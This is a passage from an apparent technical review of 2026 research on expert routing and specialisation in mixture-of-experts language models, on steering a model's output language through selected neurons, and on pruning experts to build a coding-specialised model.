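Routing counts show which experts receive a token, but not why the router chose them. Researchers proposed several explanations in 2026, based on the mathematics of the router, the features that predict its choices, the jobs that experts seem to do, and the neurons inside them.

### Similar vectors get similar experts

A router multiplies a token's vector x by a matrix Wᵣ, which gives one score per expert. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, point out that two tokens with similar vectors must therefore get similar scores. (This is not the team that described standing committees.) Their inequality limits how far the scores of tokens x and x′ can differ:

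‖Wᵣx − Wᵣx′‖ ≤ ‖WᵣΠ‖ × ‖Π(x − x′)‖ + ‖Wᵣ(I − Π)(x − x′)‖

Here Π keeps only the main directions in which the model's vectors lie, and I − Π keeps the rest. ‖WᵣΠ‖ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch a vector in the main directions. The two tokens' scores can differ by at most this factor times the distance between the tokens in the main directions, plus the contribution from the other directions. If the factor is 2, the distance is 0.1 and the last term is negligible, the two sets of scores are at most 0.2 apart.

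Tokens with similar scores usually go to the same experts, but not always, because the router applies a cutoff. If two tokens' scores are a distance of 0.2 apart, one expert's lead over another can differ between them by at most 0.28. Both tokens therefore go to the same experts if, for one of them, the last expert chosen leads the first one rejected by 0.5, but they may not if that lead is only 0.01. Wang and colleagues tested how much the minor directions matter by keeping only the 1,200 main directions out of 2,048. The highest-scoring expert rarely changed, but more than 40% of tokens had a different expert in sixth place, though some of these changes would only reorder the chosen experts.

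Tokens with similar router scores do not necessarily have similar vectors. Wᵣ has one row per expert, often 32 to 128, while the vectors have thousands of dimensions, so most of the ways in which two vectors can differ do not affect the scores. In five models, pairs of tokens with similar vectors had similar scores, but pairs with very different vectors sometimes did too. The paper's abstract calls similar vectors "necessary and sufficient" for similar expert use, but these results support only "sufficient".

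In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the token "apple" went to largely the same experts in an everyday sentence and in program code. In later layers, where attention has added more information from the surrounding text, the two uses shared fewer experts. A six-token sentence placed in everyday and medical contexts gave the same result. These are only two examples, but they contradict the finding by Xue and colleagues that routing in OpenMoE hardly depends on context. Wang and colleagues suspect that OpenMoE had too little training.

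Domain specialisation is still possible, because a linear router can send biology texts to the same experts if their vectors lie close together. Wang and colleagues observed a similar pattern when they compared 100 general web texts with 100 mathematical ones. Texts from the same collection had more similar vectors than texts from different collections, and texts with similar vectors used similar experts. On this account, specialisation comes mainly from the vectors the router receives, but why the model arranges them by domain remains unexplained. The router still matters, since a different Wᵣ would divide the same vectors differently.

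Their other experiments show that the vectors reflect more than subject matter. They compared how three mixture-of-experts models routed solutions that 60 models had written to 30 competition problems. Two solutions to the same problem by different writers shared about 60% of their most-used experts, no more than two solutions to different problems by the same writer did. The writer's style therefore affected routing about as much as the choice of problem did. All the texts were mathematical, so the experiment provides little evidence about how routing differs between mathematics and law.

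Routing can also depend on what the model is about to write. In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and an encyclopaedia passage about Wimbledon used almost identical experts while the model was reading them, but the routing diverged once it began to answer the exam question. The team's likely explanation for the similarity is that gpt-oss opens every reply in the same format, and its last layers prepare this opening whatever the prompt is about. The similarity was weaker when the team removed the chat formatting. This is another reason to distrust the standing-committee result, which came from the last token of each exam question, where a model prepares its reply.

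### How load balancing can erase a domain

The load-balancing loss, which penalises uneven use of experts, also shapes what the router responds to. Wang and colleagues analyse a simple case in which every token's vector is the sum of a part shared by all tokens and a part of its own. If the shared part raises one expert's score more than the others', that expert receives too many tokens. The loss is therefore lowest when the shared part adds the same amount to every expert's score and so has no influence on routing.

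What the tokens share depends on the batch, the set of texts over which the loss is calculated. Suppose a batch contains only Python files and the layer has two experts. The shared part includes whatever distinguishes Python from other text. If μ has a score of 2 for expert 1 and 0 for expert 2, expert 1 gets a routing weight of about 0.88 on a typical token. Training reduces this imbalance by removing the shared part's effect on routing, which spreads Python over both experts. In a large batch of mixed text, the shared part is only what all text has in common. The router can work without that part and still send Python to one expert and French to the other.

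This could explain a result that Wang and colleagues cite from *Demons in the Detail* (2025) by Qiu, Huang and colleagues. When training balanced the load within each small batch instead of across the whole training batch, the finished model used the same experts for every topic. Lasy and colleagues similarly argue that a small batch covers few subjects, so balancing it forces the router to divide each subject among many experts.

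The proof assumes that all scores are small and that the router learns only to balance its load, whereas real routers also learn to predict text. Wang and colleagues did not train models to test the proof, but they found that token vectors in gpt-oss-20b grow more alike in deeper layers, while the router gives little weight to the direction they share. The router in Trinity Mini, which balances its experts without a loss term, did not suppress this shared direction. However, Trinity Mini's developers also used a different optimiser, and its token vectors did not grow more alike with depth, so its router had less to suppress.

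### Many unrelated features per expert

Even if similar vectors go to the same expert, that expert may receive several separate groups of them. Lasy and colleagues call this the *superposed specialisation hypothesis*, meaning that each expert handles many narrow, largely unrelated features rather than one coherent domain.

To test it, they looked for the sparse autoencoder features that lead the router to choose each expert. An expert's *margin* is its score minus the score it has to beat to be in the top k. A feature's contribution is its activation times the rate at which the margin changes along the feature's direction. For example, a feature with an activation of 3 and a rate of 0.2 adds 0.6 to the margin. If the margin is 0.4, removing the feature would lower it to −0.2 and the router would choose another expert. They preferred features that contribute more on tokens the expert receives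 than on tokens it doesn't.

They took the 20 best features for each expert, had a language model describe each one, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. They reasoned that an expert's 20 features would fall into one cluster if it served a single coherent domain, compared with about 16.6 clusters if the features were random. The actual averages were 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE and 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b. Experts are therefore more coherent than chance, but these averages are only about a third of the way from the random figure to a single cluster.

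The prediction of one cluster is probably too strict. With 50 clusters for all kinds of text, a domain such as medicine could easily cover several. The count also doesn't show how the features are distributed. An expert with ten features in one cluster and ten scattered over ten others would have features in 11 clusters, even though half of them concern one theme.

The team also assigned each feature to at most one expert, which may well inflate the spread. Suppose two experts both respond to 20 medical features, and the first responds slightly more strongly to 15 of them. The second expert keeps only five and fills the rest of its list with weaker features, which may concern any subject. Such overlaps should be common, because the router sends each token to four experts in gpt-oss-20b and eight in OLMoE. But there are about 512 features per expert in OLMoE and 4,096 in gpt-oss, so an expert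 that loses some may still have other strong ones. The rule could also keep general features, such as punctuation, from appearing on every expert's list. Lasy and colleagues do not report the count without the rule, so the size and even the direction of its effect are uncertain.

In a test that did not depend on the clusters, the team predicted the router's choices in a middle layer of each model, first from the token alone and then from all the features active on it. The F1 score rose from 0.30 to 0.73 in gpt-oss-20b and from 0.56 to 0.74 in OLMoE, so the token alone explains much more of the routing in OLMoE. Predictions generally improved as the team used more features per token. This shows that routing depends on many features, but a broad, coherent domain would also involve many.

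The RouterInterp method describes each expert using 45 features. For each feature, it collects passages in which the feature is active, some where the token goes to the expert and others where it goes elsewhere. A language model compares the two groups and writes a description of the expert. One expert in gpt-oss-20b handles words for bruises and other injuries, code and scientific notation, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes.

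A second language model then used each description to predict whether the expert was active in new passages. The expert was active in 15% of them. The F1 score averaged 0.49 in gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 in OLMoE. Using a list of the expert's most frequent tokens instead gave 0.30 and 0.34, and answering "active" every time would give 0.26. The descriptions are therefore useful but far from complete, and in gpt-oss-20b more than half of the predicted activations were wrong.

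People also judged 150 of the examples. They agreed with the language model on 86% of them and with one another on 81%. This supports using a language model as the judge, but it does not make the descriptions any more accurate.

### Labelling experts by what they do

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue more optimistically that an expert performs a narrow task that a single sentence can describe, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language used for scientific papers. To label an expert, they found the 20 passages in which it adds the most to the residual stream at any one token. They measured this addition as the router's weight times the length of the expert's output vector, because an expert chosen by the router may still add very little. A language model then wrote the label based on these passages and the words the expert made more probable.

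An expert in the first layers of OLMoE completes chemical terms from pieces such as "amine". Another handles patents and legal citations, and one in the last layers closes LaTeX brackets. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an expert responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran.

A second language model checked each label by using it to distinguish ten passages in which the expert was active from ten in which it was not. Most labels had F1 scores above 0.8, compared with 0.67 for always answering "active". Lasy and colleagues point out that the positive examples came from the passages where the expert was most active. When they tested the same labelling method under stricter conditions, it scored only 0.38 in gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 in OLMoE. In OLMoE, 19% of experts scored zero because their labels were too narrow. The labels seem to describe what an expert does when it is most active and to miss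 much of its other work.

Herbst and colleagues also tested whether the labels predict an expert's effect on the output. For 30 experts in OLMoE, they wrote sentences containing a word that should activate the expert and a later word that the expert should make more probable. In "the elephant in the room", these were "the" and "room". In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the second word. However, only eight experts in a layer are active on each token, so any active expert with a positive contribution would pass this test. The result mainly confirms that the labels predict when the router chooses the expert. In sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time, close to the 87.5% expected by chance.

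Their argument that experts specialise in tasks rather than broad domains rests partly on how experts treat different groups of words. They sorted the model's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters, then used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the words each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. In late layers of OLMoE, the divergence was much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. But splitting a cluster can never lower this divergence, and raises it whenever the expert favours one part over another relative to the layer average. The smaller clusters were not exact subdivisions of the larger ones, but using more clusters was still likely to produce a higher divergence.

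Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, avoid choosing categories in advance. They trained sparse autoencoders on the combined output of all the experts in a layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B. This output is a weighted sum, and the encoder is linear apart from a fixed offset and a final cutoff. The activation of an active feature i therefore divides exactly among the experts:

fᵢ = Σ gⱼ (wᵢ · uⱼ) + bᵢ

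Here gⱼ is the router's weight for expert j, uⱼ is that expert's output, and wᵢ and bᵢ belong to the autoencoder. If one expert adds 3 to a feature, another adds 1 and a third subtracts 0.5, the team gives the first two experts shares of 75% and 25% and ignores the third. They averaged the shares over 1.5 billion tokens and said an expert *dominates* a feature if its share is at least 20%. If the layer's 128 experts had equal shares, each would have less than 1%.

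In layer 30, 62% of about a million features had exactly one dominating expert. On a given token, the expert that contributed most to a feature's activation supplied 51% of it on average, although the largest router weight averaged 23%. Most pairs of experts dominated almost no features in common, but the 20% threshold for dominance makes low overlap likely, because at most five experts can dominate the same feature.

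GPT-5.5 then described up to 2,000 features for each expert. The team checked four of the resulting themes by asking GPT-5.5 how many of the descriptions fit each one:

| Theme of the expert | Its own features that fit (%) | Other experts' features that fit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Java | 86.7 | 1.9 |
| Front-end web development | 78.6 | 3.5 |
| Geometry | 78.1 | 2.0 |
| Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1 | 6.7 |

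These experts are far more coherent than the ones in gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE, and their specialities are narrower than code or mathematics as a whole. But GPT-5.5 both wrote and judged the descriptions, and four experts out of 128 may not be typical. Another expert in the same layer combines algorithms with exercise and health, which looks like superposed specialisation. Zhuo and colleagues did not establish whether the model depends on these experts. They hypothesise that removing one would mainly affect the features it dominates.

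When the researchers grouped all 128 expert labels into domains, 28 experts fell under computing, 20 under mathematics and reasoning, and 21 under the form of text, such as punctuation and document structure. Art appeared in only one label. The researchers suggest that the number of experts in a domain depends on how much of the training data covers it, but Qwen3's developers have not published its data mix.

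Part of the disagreement with Lasy and colleagues could arise because RouterInterp examines the features that lead the router to choose an expert, while Zhuo and colleagues examine the features the expert helps to produce. A Java expert could receive many tokens from other kinds of text but contribute little on them. The disagreement may also arise partly because Qwen3 has more experts per layer (128, compared with 64 in OLMoE and 32 in gpt-oss-20b).

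### Domain neurons inside mixed experts

An expert could also serve several domains with different neurons. Zhou and colleagues tested this with *routing-aware magnitude profiling* (RAMP), which scores neuron i in expert e on a collection of text:

RAMP = ‖wᵢ‖ × √( Σₜ [pₑ(t) aᵢ(t)]² )

The sum runs over all tokens t. For each token, the score multiplies the neuron's activation aᵢ, the router's weight pₑ for its expert, and the length of the neuron's output vector wᵢ. For example, a neuron with an activation of 2, a router weight of 0.1 and an output vector of length 0.5 scores 0.1 on a single token. Another with an activation of only 0.5 scores 0.2 if its router weight is 0.4 and its output vector has length 1. A neuron scores zero on any token that the router doesn't send to its expert.

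They applied it to chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code in six models. Every domain except code had both multiple-choice and free-generation versions, making nine groups of text. The overlaps given at the start, 58 to 74% within a group and 15 to 24% between groups, are for the top 6.25% of neurons. For the top 1%, they were 51 to 68% and 8 to 13%. Format also had a large effect, so some apparent mathematics neurons may really be responding to exam questions.

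Each domain's neurons were concentrated in relatively few experts. That alone could make two samples from the same domain share neurons, so the team calculated how much overlap to expect if they picked the same number of neurons from each expert at random. The actual overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher. A domain therefore tends to use particular neurons within an expert as well as particular experts.

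The team then asked whether different domains favour different experts. They took the neurons selected for only one of the nine groups and measured how over-represented each group was in each expert. If half of an expert's exclusive neurons belong to code, and code has 10% of all exclusive neurons in the layer, code is over-represented there by a factor of five. They called the expert *enriched* for code if this was more than chance could explain. The table gives averages per group:

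| Model | Enriched experts (%) | Exclusive neurons they hold (%) | Correlation with routing | Extra share of own domain's routing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16.2 | 83.1 | 0.67 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 13.6 | 83.0 | 0.57 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.4 | 83.4 | 0.57 | 20.7 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 18.1 | 83.3 | 0.65 | 19.6 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 23.3 | 66.4 | 0.37 | 3.7 |
| OLMoE | 17.5 | 72.4 | 0.64 | 13.5 |

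The correlation compares how enriched an expert is for a domain with how strongly the router prefers it for that domain on new text. The last column shows how much larger a share of the routing enriched experts receive on their own domain than on the others. Both are clearly positive in most models, but weak in Qwen1.5-MoE. With nine groups, these percentages mean that the average expert is enriched for between one and two of them, so experts receive a mix of domains in uneven proportions.

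RAMP includes the router's weight, so an expert that receives many medical tokens will tend to have high-scoring medical neurons. This explains part of the correlation between the scores and routing. When Zhou and colleagues corrected for how often each expert was used, the correlations remained positive but fell to between 0.16 and 0.38. They also report from ablation that the model relies on a domain's top neurons, but this does not by itself make the neurons domain-necessary, because the top sets include neurons that matter to several domains.

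### When the neurons settle

Routing in OLMoE settles early in training, but Zhou and colleagues found that the neurons inside its experts keep changing. They ranked neurons by RAMP score at each saved checkpoint, and ranked experts by the sum of their neurons' scores. Between neighbouring checkpoints of OLMoE's pre-training, the rankings typically correlated at 0.94 for neurons and 0.99 for experts. In OpenMoE, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.92. These small changes accumulated, so the neuron rankings at the first and last checkpoints correlated at only 0.34 in OLMoE and 0.45 in OpenMoE.

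Sums over many neurons tend to be more stable than single neurons, which could explain part of the gap between the two levels. But neurons also changed places when routing hardly changed. The team had selected 240 OLMoE cases for this pattern, and it held on new text in 209 of them, with at most 5% of the routing load shifting while the neuron correlation stayed below 0.90. The difference between domains was nevertheless present after 20 billion training tokens. A rough division therefore appears early and the individual neurons settle later, as Zhang and colleagues found in older models.

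Training after pre-training changed the rankings much less. The largest change came from first fine-tuning the base model on example answers, where the neuron correlation was 0.97 in OLMoE and 0.85 in Instella, another open model. Later steps barely changed the rankings.

### Do the accounts fit together?

Zhou and colleagues argue that their results reconcile the earlier findings. If an expert contains neurons for several domains but more for some than others, routing can strongly favour a domain even though no expert is dedicated to it. This is also compatible with the geometry argument, because the vectors that determine the routing also determine which neurons respond.

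The results also show that token identity cannot be the whole explanation. Part of the overlap between domains came from tokens that occur in all of them, but when the analysis included only those shared tokens, most of the difference between domains remained. As with "apple", the context affects how the model processes a word.

They do not settle how coherent an expert is. The five subject areas are too broad to distinguish an expert for geometry from one that handles geometry, brand names and electrical parts, since both could be enriched for mathematics. Lasy et al. and Zhuo et al. studied different models with different methods. Running both methods on the same layer of Qwen3, and counting clusters for all 128 experts, would show how much of their disagreement comes from the difference in models.

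## Can the language a model writes in be changed through selected neurons?

A model asked a question in Indonesian sometimes answers in English, even though it can write Indonesian. Since 2024, researchers have tried to correct this by raising the activations of neurons associated with the desired language. This often works, although naming the language in the prompt usually works better. Researchers have also tried raising these activations to improve a model's performance on tasks in that language, but the gains have been small at best.

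### The intervention step by step

To make a model answer a Spanish question in Chinese, researchers typically do the following:

1. Select neurons for Spanish and for Chinese, using a score such as LAPE.
2. Run the model on Chinese text and record each Chinese neuron's typical activation, usually its mean or median.
3. Ask the question in Spanish. While the model reads and answers, hold the Spanish neurons at zero and the Chinese ones at their typical values.
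4. Use a language classifier to check which language the answer is in.

The weights stay the same, so the model returns to normal as soon as the intervention stops. Some studies skip the Spanish neurons in step 3 and raise only the Chinese ones.

Tang and colleagues raised the activation of LLaMA-2 70B's neurons for the language of the question. The share of answers in the right language rose from 70% to 96% on average over six languages, with the largest gain in Indonesian, from 40% to 99%. GPT-4's ratings of the answers rose by an average of only 0.16 points out of 10, which is within the noise of this test. In one published example, the model answered a Spanish question in fluent Chinese, apart from the first word, "Time", after the team suppressed the Spanish neurons and raised the Chinese ones.

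Kojima and colleagues set 2,000 neurons per language to their median values and had three smaller models generate 100 texts without a prompt. The share of texts in the intended language, averaged over six languages, rose from 9% to 88% in XGLM-564M and from 12% to 93% in BLOOM-1.7B, but only from 15% to 36% in LLaMA-2 7B.

Half of these neurons had the lowest average precision, meaning they are the least active on the language in question. Keeping their activity low can matter more than activating the highest-scoring neurons. In BLOOM, setting only the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons for Chinese produced Chinese in 1% of texts, while setting only the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones produced it in 89%.

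The generated texts were often poor. The paper's Spanish example from XGLM is just a list of South American countries that keeps repeating Uruguay and Paraguay. When the team changed many more neurons, the text broke down and the classifier could no longer identify the language.

### Adding instead of replacing

Setting a neuron to a fixed value erases any difference between tokens. In what they call *language arithmetics*, Gurgurov and colleagues instead add the neuron's average activation on the target language, bᵢ, to whatever value it already has:

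aᵢ ← aᵢ + bᵢ

If a neuron has activations of −0.2 and 0.6 on two tokens and bᵢ is 1.2, replacing them with bᵢ gives 1.2 for both, while adding bᵢ gives 1.0 and 1.8. To suppress the source language, its neurons' activations are multiplied by zero.

They asked Llama-3.1-8B six short questions, such as "What is your name?", in 21 languages and tried to force the answers into each of the others. They also tested DiffMean, which adds the difference between a neuron's average on the target language and its average on the other 20. The success rates, in per cent, depended on the method and on how many neurons LAPE selected:

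| Method | Raise target only, top 1% | Raise target only, top 5% | Also suppress source, top 1% | Also suppress source, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 30.5 | 43.3 | 42.3 | 55.4 |
| Replacement | 23.1 | 32.8 | 35.7 | 42.8 |
| DiffMean | 28.5 | 37.5 | 40.5 | 51.2 |

Gurgurov and colleagues think addition works best because it disturbs the model less. The DiffMean results support this. DiffMean and replacement should leave a neuron at roughly the same average value, but DiffMean keeps the variation between tokens, and it did better than replacement. Addition pushes neurons somewhat further than DiffMean, which may explain why addition did better still.

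Even the best method failed almost half the time. It worked best for languages with plenty of training text, such as Chinese, Korean, Japanese and German, and was unreliable for those with less. Script may also affect the measurement, because a classifier can recognise Korean from a few characters but may confuse a short Danish answer with a Norwegian one.

Forcing a model to write in a particular language may also change what it says. When asked in Russian where it was from and forced to answer in German, the model said it came from Germany. When asked its name in French and forced to answer in Korean, it gave a common Korean name. These questions have no correct answer, so the examples don't show whether the model's answers to factual questions would change too.

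In another experiment, the team asked Llama 70 questions in English while suppressing the neurons for one major language after another. With only the English neurons suppressed, Llama sometimes answered in Spanish, French or Russian. When the team also suppressed French, it switched mostly to Russian. After they added Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, it switched to Russian, Arabic or Chinese, and after they added German, Russian and Arabic, to Thai, Vietnamese or Chinese. Gurgurov and colleagues call these *fallback* languages. Some answers stayed in English throughout.

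Setting the neurons to zero was not enough to produce this effect. The team had to set them to −1 in Llama and −2.5 in Mistral-Nemo, which makes each neuron push the residual stream in the opposite direction. The fallback order therefore shows the effect of pushing a model away from English, not just of removing its English neurons.

### Steering compared with asking

*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* tested 18 languages in six models from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and SeaLLMs families. The study reports an average success rate above 90% for its best methods, but its measure is easier to satisfy than a change of output language. It counts a success whenever the intervention raises

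log p(answer in the target language) − log p(answer in the original language)

Suppose the probability of the Chinese answer rises from 0.001 to 0.002 while the Indonesian answer's stays at 0.6. This counts as a success, although the model would still answer in Indonesian.

Its translation tests are more informative. The prompt either named the target language or asked only for a translation into "the target language". Kojima and colleagues had run a similar comparison. The examples below give BLEU scores, out of 100, for overlap with a reference translation. The LLaMA-2 rows come from Kojima's team and the others from the amplification study:

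| Model and target language | Neither | Steering only | Naming only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B, German | 2.6 | 17.7 | 32.8 | 24.4 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, Japanese | 0.3 | 10.4 | 24.3 | 19.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, French | 0.6 | 4.5 | 41.9 | 37.7 |
| SeaLLMs-v3 7B, French | 0.3 | 25.0 | 30.5 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Indonesian | 1.1 | 25.0 | 21.3 | 23.4 |

Steering greatly raises the score when the prompt doesn't name the language to use. But naming the language usually gives a better translation than steering does, and adding steering to such a prompt often makes the translation worse. The Indonesian result for Qwen is one of the exceptions.

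A language named in the prompt is also hard to override. When the prompt asked LLaMA-2 7B for German, raising the activation of another language's neurons produced that language in at most 3% of cases. Kojima and colleagues suggest that the prompt activates the German neurons, which then compete with the others. In the one clear exception, the prompt asked for Japanese, and raising the activation of the Chinese neurons turned 96% of the translations into Chinese, perhaps because the two languages share many neurons in this model.

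### Making Hindi or Spanish the default

Steering could be more useful when nobody has told the model which language to use. Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) developed a method called Neural FOXP2 that aims to make Hindi or Spanish the default language of LLaMA-3 8B. It works with sparse autoencoder features instead of single neurons:

1. Score each feature by how much more active it is on Hindi sentences than on their English equivalents, multiplied by how much a small increase in the feature shifts probability from English to Hindi tokens.
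2. Take the difference between the Hindi and English activations of the best features for many sentence pairs, and find the few directions that account for most of it.
3. As the model generates text, push the features along those directions and subtract part of their usual English pattern. Do this only in a band of early to middle layers.

One study measured a model's default language as the total probability of Hindi tokens minus that of English tokens at the start of the answer. Editing the selected features raised this difference from −0.55 to +0.30. The equivalent difference for Spanish rose from −0.52 to +0.30. For Hindi, a combined score that also uses a language classifier rose from 0.10 to 0.78. Editing the same number of random features raised it only to 0.15.

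An instruction to answer in Hindi reached only 0.38, which is surprisingly low because LLaMA-2 7B followed an instruction to write German or Japanese almost every time in Kojima's tests. The 0.38 may understate how well an instruction works, either because the prompts were different or because the test focused on the first few tokens.

The Hindi edit may work partly by favouring Devanagari script. Saha and colleagues control for script when defining a Hindi feature, and they exclude transliterated text from their main evaluation. But they leave a comparison of romanised and Devanagari prompts to future work, and warn that the edit could increase romanised or mixed-script output. Script cannot explain the Spanish result, since Spanish uses the same alphabet as English.

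According to the abstract, the method improves performance in translation, question answering, inference and summarisation, but the average task score in the main results falls by 0.01. The paper distinguishes a model's default language from its proficiency, and says that the edit cannot create competence the model lacks.

### Does steering improve a model's ability?

The amplification study tested the same distinction with multiple tasks. It set each neuron to a high value, the largest average it had reached on any sentence in its language, and measured the change in accuracy. Averaged over the six models, the changes in percentage points were:

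| Task | Neurons for the language of the task | Neurons for another language |
|---|---|---|
| Regional knowledge (Include-lite) | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (XWinograd) | +0.2 | −5.5 |
| Cause and effect (XCOPA) | −0.1 | −3.3 |

On average, raising the activity of a language's own neurons barely improved results in that language, and raising another language's neurons made them worse. Some individual languages gained more, by up to 10%. Raising the English neurons lowered accuracy on XWinograd in every model.

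Mondal and colleagues asked whether language neurons could help a model transfer a skill from English to another language. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B on English examples of two tasks. In XNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In XQuAD, it finds the answer to a question in a passage. They then tested other languages while setting the neurons of the test language to fixed values. These are the results for LAPE's neurons in Llama, with accuracy for XNLI and exact matches for XQuAD, both in per cent:

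| Task and language | No change | Mean | 90th percentile | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 79.8 |
| XNLI, Hindi | 75.0 | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 |
| XNLI, Urdu | 70.0 | 70.4 | 69.3 | 68.5 |
| XQuAD, Vietnamese | 41 | 40 | 31 | 32 |
| XQuAD, Hindi | 38 | 40 | 36 | 23 |
| XQuAD, Chinese | 56 | 10 | 3 | 33 |

The largest XNLI gain in either model, with either method of selecting neurons, was 0.6 points. Results on XQuAD varied more. Llama's score in Chinese rose from 56% to 61% with neurons chosen by the team's own percentile score, but fell to 10% with LAPE's neurons. With LAPE's neurons, a more lenient score that credits partly correct answers fell only from 77.5 to 62.8, so many of the answers were probably close but not exact.

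Mondal and colleagues say that setting neurons to zero does not greatly harm task performance. That is true of XNLI, but the XQuAD scores in the table fell by 9 to 23 points. As in the ablation studies, the test with fixed options, here XNLI, was less sensitive.

Fine-tuning the selected neurons with LoRA gave XNLI accuracy of 80.1% to 80.2% in Vietnamese, 74.9% in Hindi and 69.8% to 70.0% in Urdu, whether the trained neurons were those for English, the target language or both. Training random neurons gave similar results. However, the experiment was unlikely to find a benefit, because all versions also trained the attention layers, which may have been enough to learn the task. The training examples were also in English, and neurons that are rarely active on English text probably learn little from them.

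Gurgurov and colleagues dispute the negative conclusion. They report improvements of up to 10–20% for some language pairs, mostly within a language family, and credit addition, a wider range of languages and the absence of fine-tuning. But on XNLI, where guessing scores 33%, Llama scored only 38% in French, 29% in Hindi and 13% in Urdu without intervention. The Urdu score suggests that the model often gave no valid answer. Hindi and Urdu improved when the team increased the activation of almost any language's neurons, so the intervention may have helped the model answer in the required form without improving its understanding.

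### Why a switch is easier than a gain in ability

Changing the output language only requires the model to switch between languages it can already write. Saha and colleagues point out that the switch also reinforces itself, because a few Hindi words at the start make more Hindi likely. A small intervention near the start can therefore change the language of the whole answer.

Holding a neuron at its Vietnamese average doesn't give reasoning the same help, because it adds the same vector whatever the question, and a constant vector carries no information about whether one sentence contradicts another. The fixed value could help a model use knowledge it already has, but it can also overwrite something the task needs. Mondal and colleagues favour overwriting as the explanation for their failures, because language neurons are often polysemantic.

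The selected neurons may also be the wrong ones for improving comprehension. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of neurons. The first kind moves a text's representation from the input language into a shared space, and the second moves it into the output language. Most neurons of the second kind are language-specific, unlike most of the first. A method that selects language-specific neurons will therefore find many that control output and miss many that help the model understand its input. This fits the results for mixture-of-experts models, where steering towards experts for mathematics or medicine slightly improved scores in other languages, but steering towards multilingual experts lowered them.

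Neurons shared between languages may be more useful for cross-lingual transfer. *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) uses these neurons to choose a *bridge language*, through which a model can work on a task in a language with little training text. Any test of such methods has to distinguish better answers from answers that are merely in the right language. One way would be to score only the questions that the model already answered in the right language before the intervention.

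## Can a domain be removed from a model, or a model reduced to one domain?

Deleting components changes a model permanently, unlike steering, which leaves the weights unchanged. A programmer who only needs help with code might want a smaller model without the parts that serve other text, while a developer worried about misuse might want to delete one dangerous subject and keep everything else. How well either works depends on how separate a domain's components are from the rest of the model.

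### Keeping half the experts

A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few experts for each token, but a computer has to hold all of them in memory. Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, tried to shrink two such models into coding specialists. One was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 256 experts in each of 40 layers and picks eight of them for each token. Jha ran it on about 3 million tokens, mostly from coding tasks, and ranked each layer's experts by an existing score called REAP:

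REAP(e) = average of gₑ(x) × ‖Eₑ(x)‖ over the tokens that expert e receives

The router's weight for the expert is gₑ(x), and ‖Eₑ(x)‖ is the length of the expert's output vector. A weight of 0.2 and a length of 10 give a score of 2. Jha deleted the lowest-ranked experts without retraining the model, then tested it on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of Python problems that are scored by running the model's programs:

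| Experts kept | Perplexity, code | Perplexity, general chat | HumanEval+ (%) | MBPP+ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.38 | 5.20 | 89.0 | 77.2 |
| 75% | 5.42 | 5.80 | 89.0 | 75.9 |
| 50% | 5.49 | 12.00 | 89.6 | 72.8 |
| 37.5% | 5.89 | 30.99 | 86.0 | 73.3 |
| 25% | 5.45 | 30.92 | 78.7 | 65.9 |

Removing half the experts raised perplexity by 2% on code and more than doubled it on general chat. Any change in the HumanEval+ score was within the noise expected from a 164-problem test, but the MBPP+ score fell by about 4.5 points, which is statistically significant.

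Jha ran the full model's own solutions back through it and found that 49% to 60% of its routing weight went to experts missing from the 25% version. This share was only about one percentage point higher for problems the 25% version failed than for those it solved. The full model therefore uses many of these experts for code but can largely do without them. Jha concludes that heavy pruning reduces the model's general capacity rather than deleting experts that particular problems need.

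The damage outside coding is harder to judge because Jha measured it only by perplexity, which proved unreliable for code. When Jha kept a random half of the experts, code perplexity improved to 4.82, but the model solved only 31% of HumanEval+. A perplexity test always gives the model correct preceding text, whereas a model writing a program has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes. The same caution applies to ablation studies that rely on perplexity alone.

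### Why the most code-specific experts are the wrong ones to keep

It might seem better to keep the experts that matter much more for code than for other text. Jha tested this with a *contrastive* score:

contrast(e) = F(e, coding text) / F(e, general text)

F is the expert's average weighted output per token, with tokens the router does not send to that expert counted as zero. The next table compares this score with other ways of choosing half the experts. Routing mass is the total weight the router gives an expert, and output length is measured without the router's weight.

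| Ranking | Qwen3.6, HumanEval+ (%) | Gemma 4, HumanEval+ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No experts removed | 89.0 | 92.7 |
| REAP | 89.6 | 76.2 |
| Routing mass | 87.2 | 89.0 |
| Output length | 88.4 | 61.0 |
| Contrastive | 20.1 | 64.0 |
| Random (average of three draws) | 26.8 | 14.2 |

In Qwen, the contrastive ranking did no better than chance. Suppose one expert has an F of 10 on both code and general text, and another has 0.2 on code and 0.02 on general text. The contrastive score is 1 for the first (10/10) and 10 for the second (0.2/0.02), so the ranking keeps the second, although the first contributes 50 times as much to code. Experts like the first may handle syntax, formatting and other work that all text requires.

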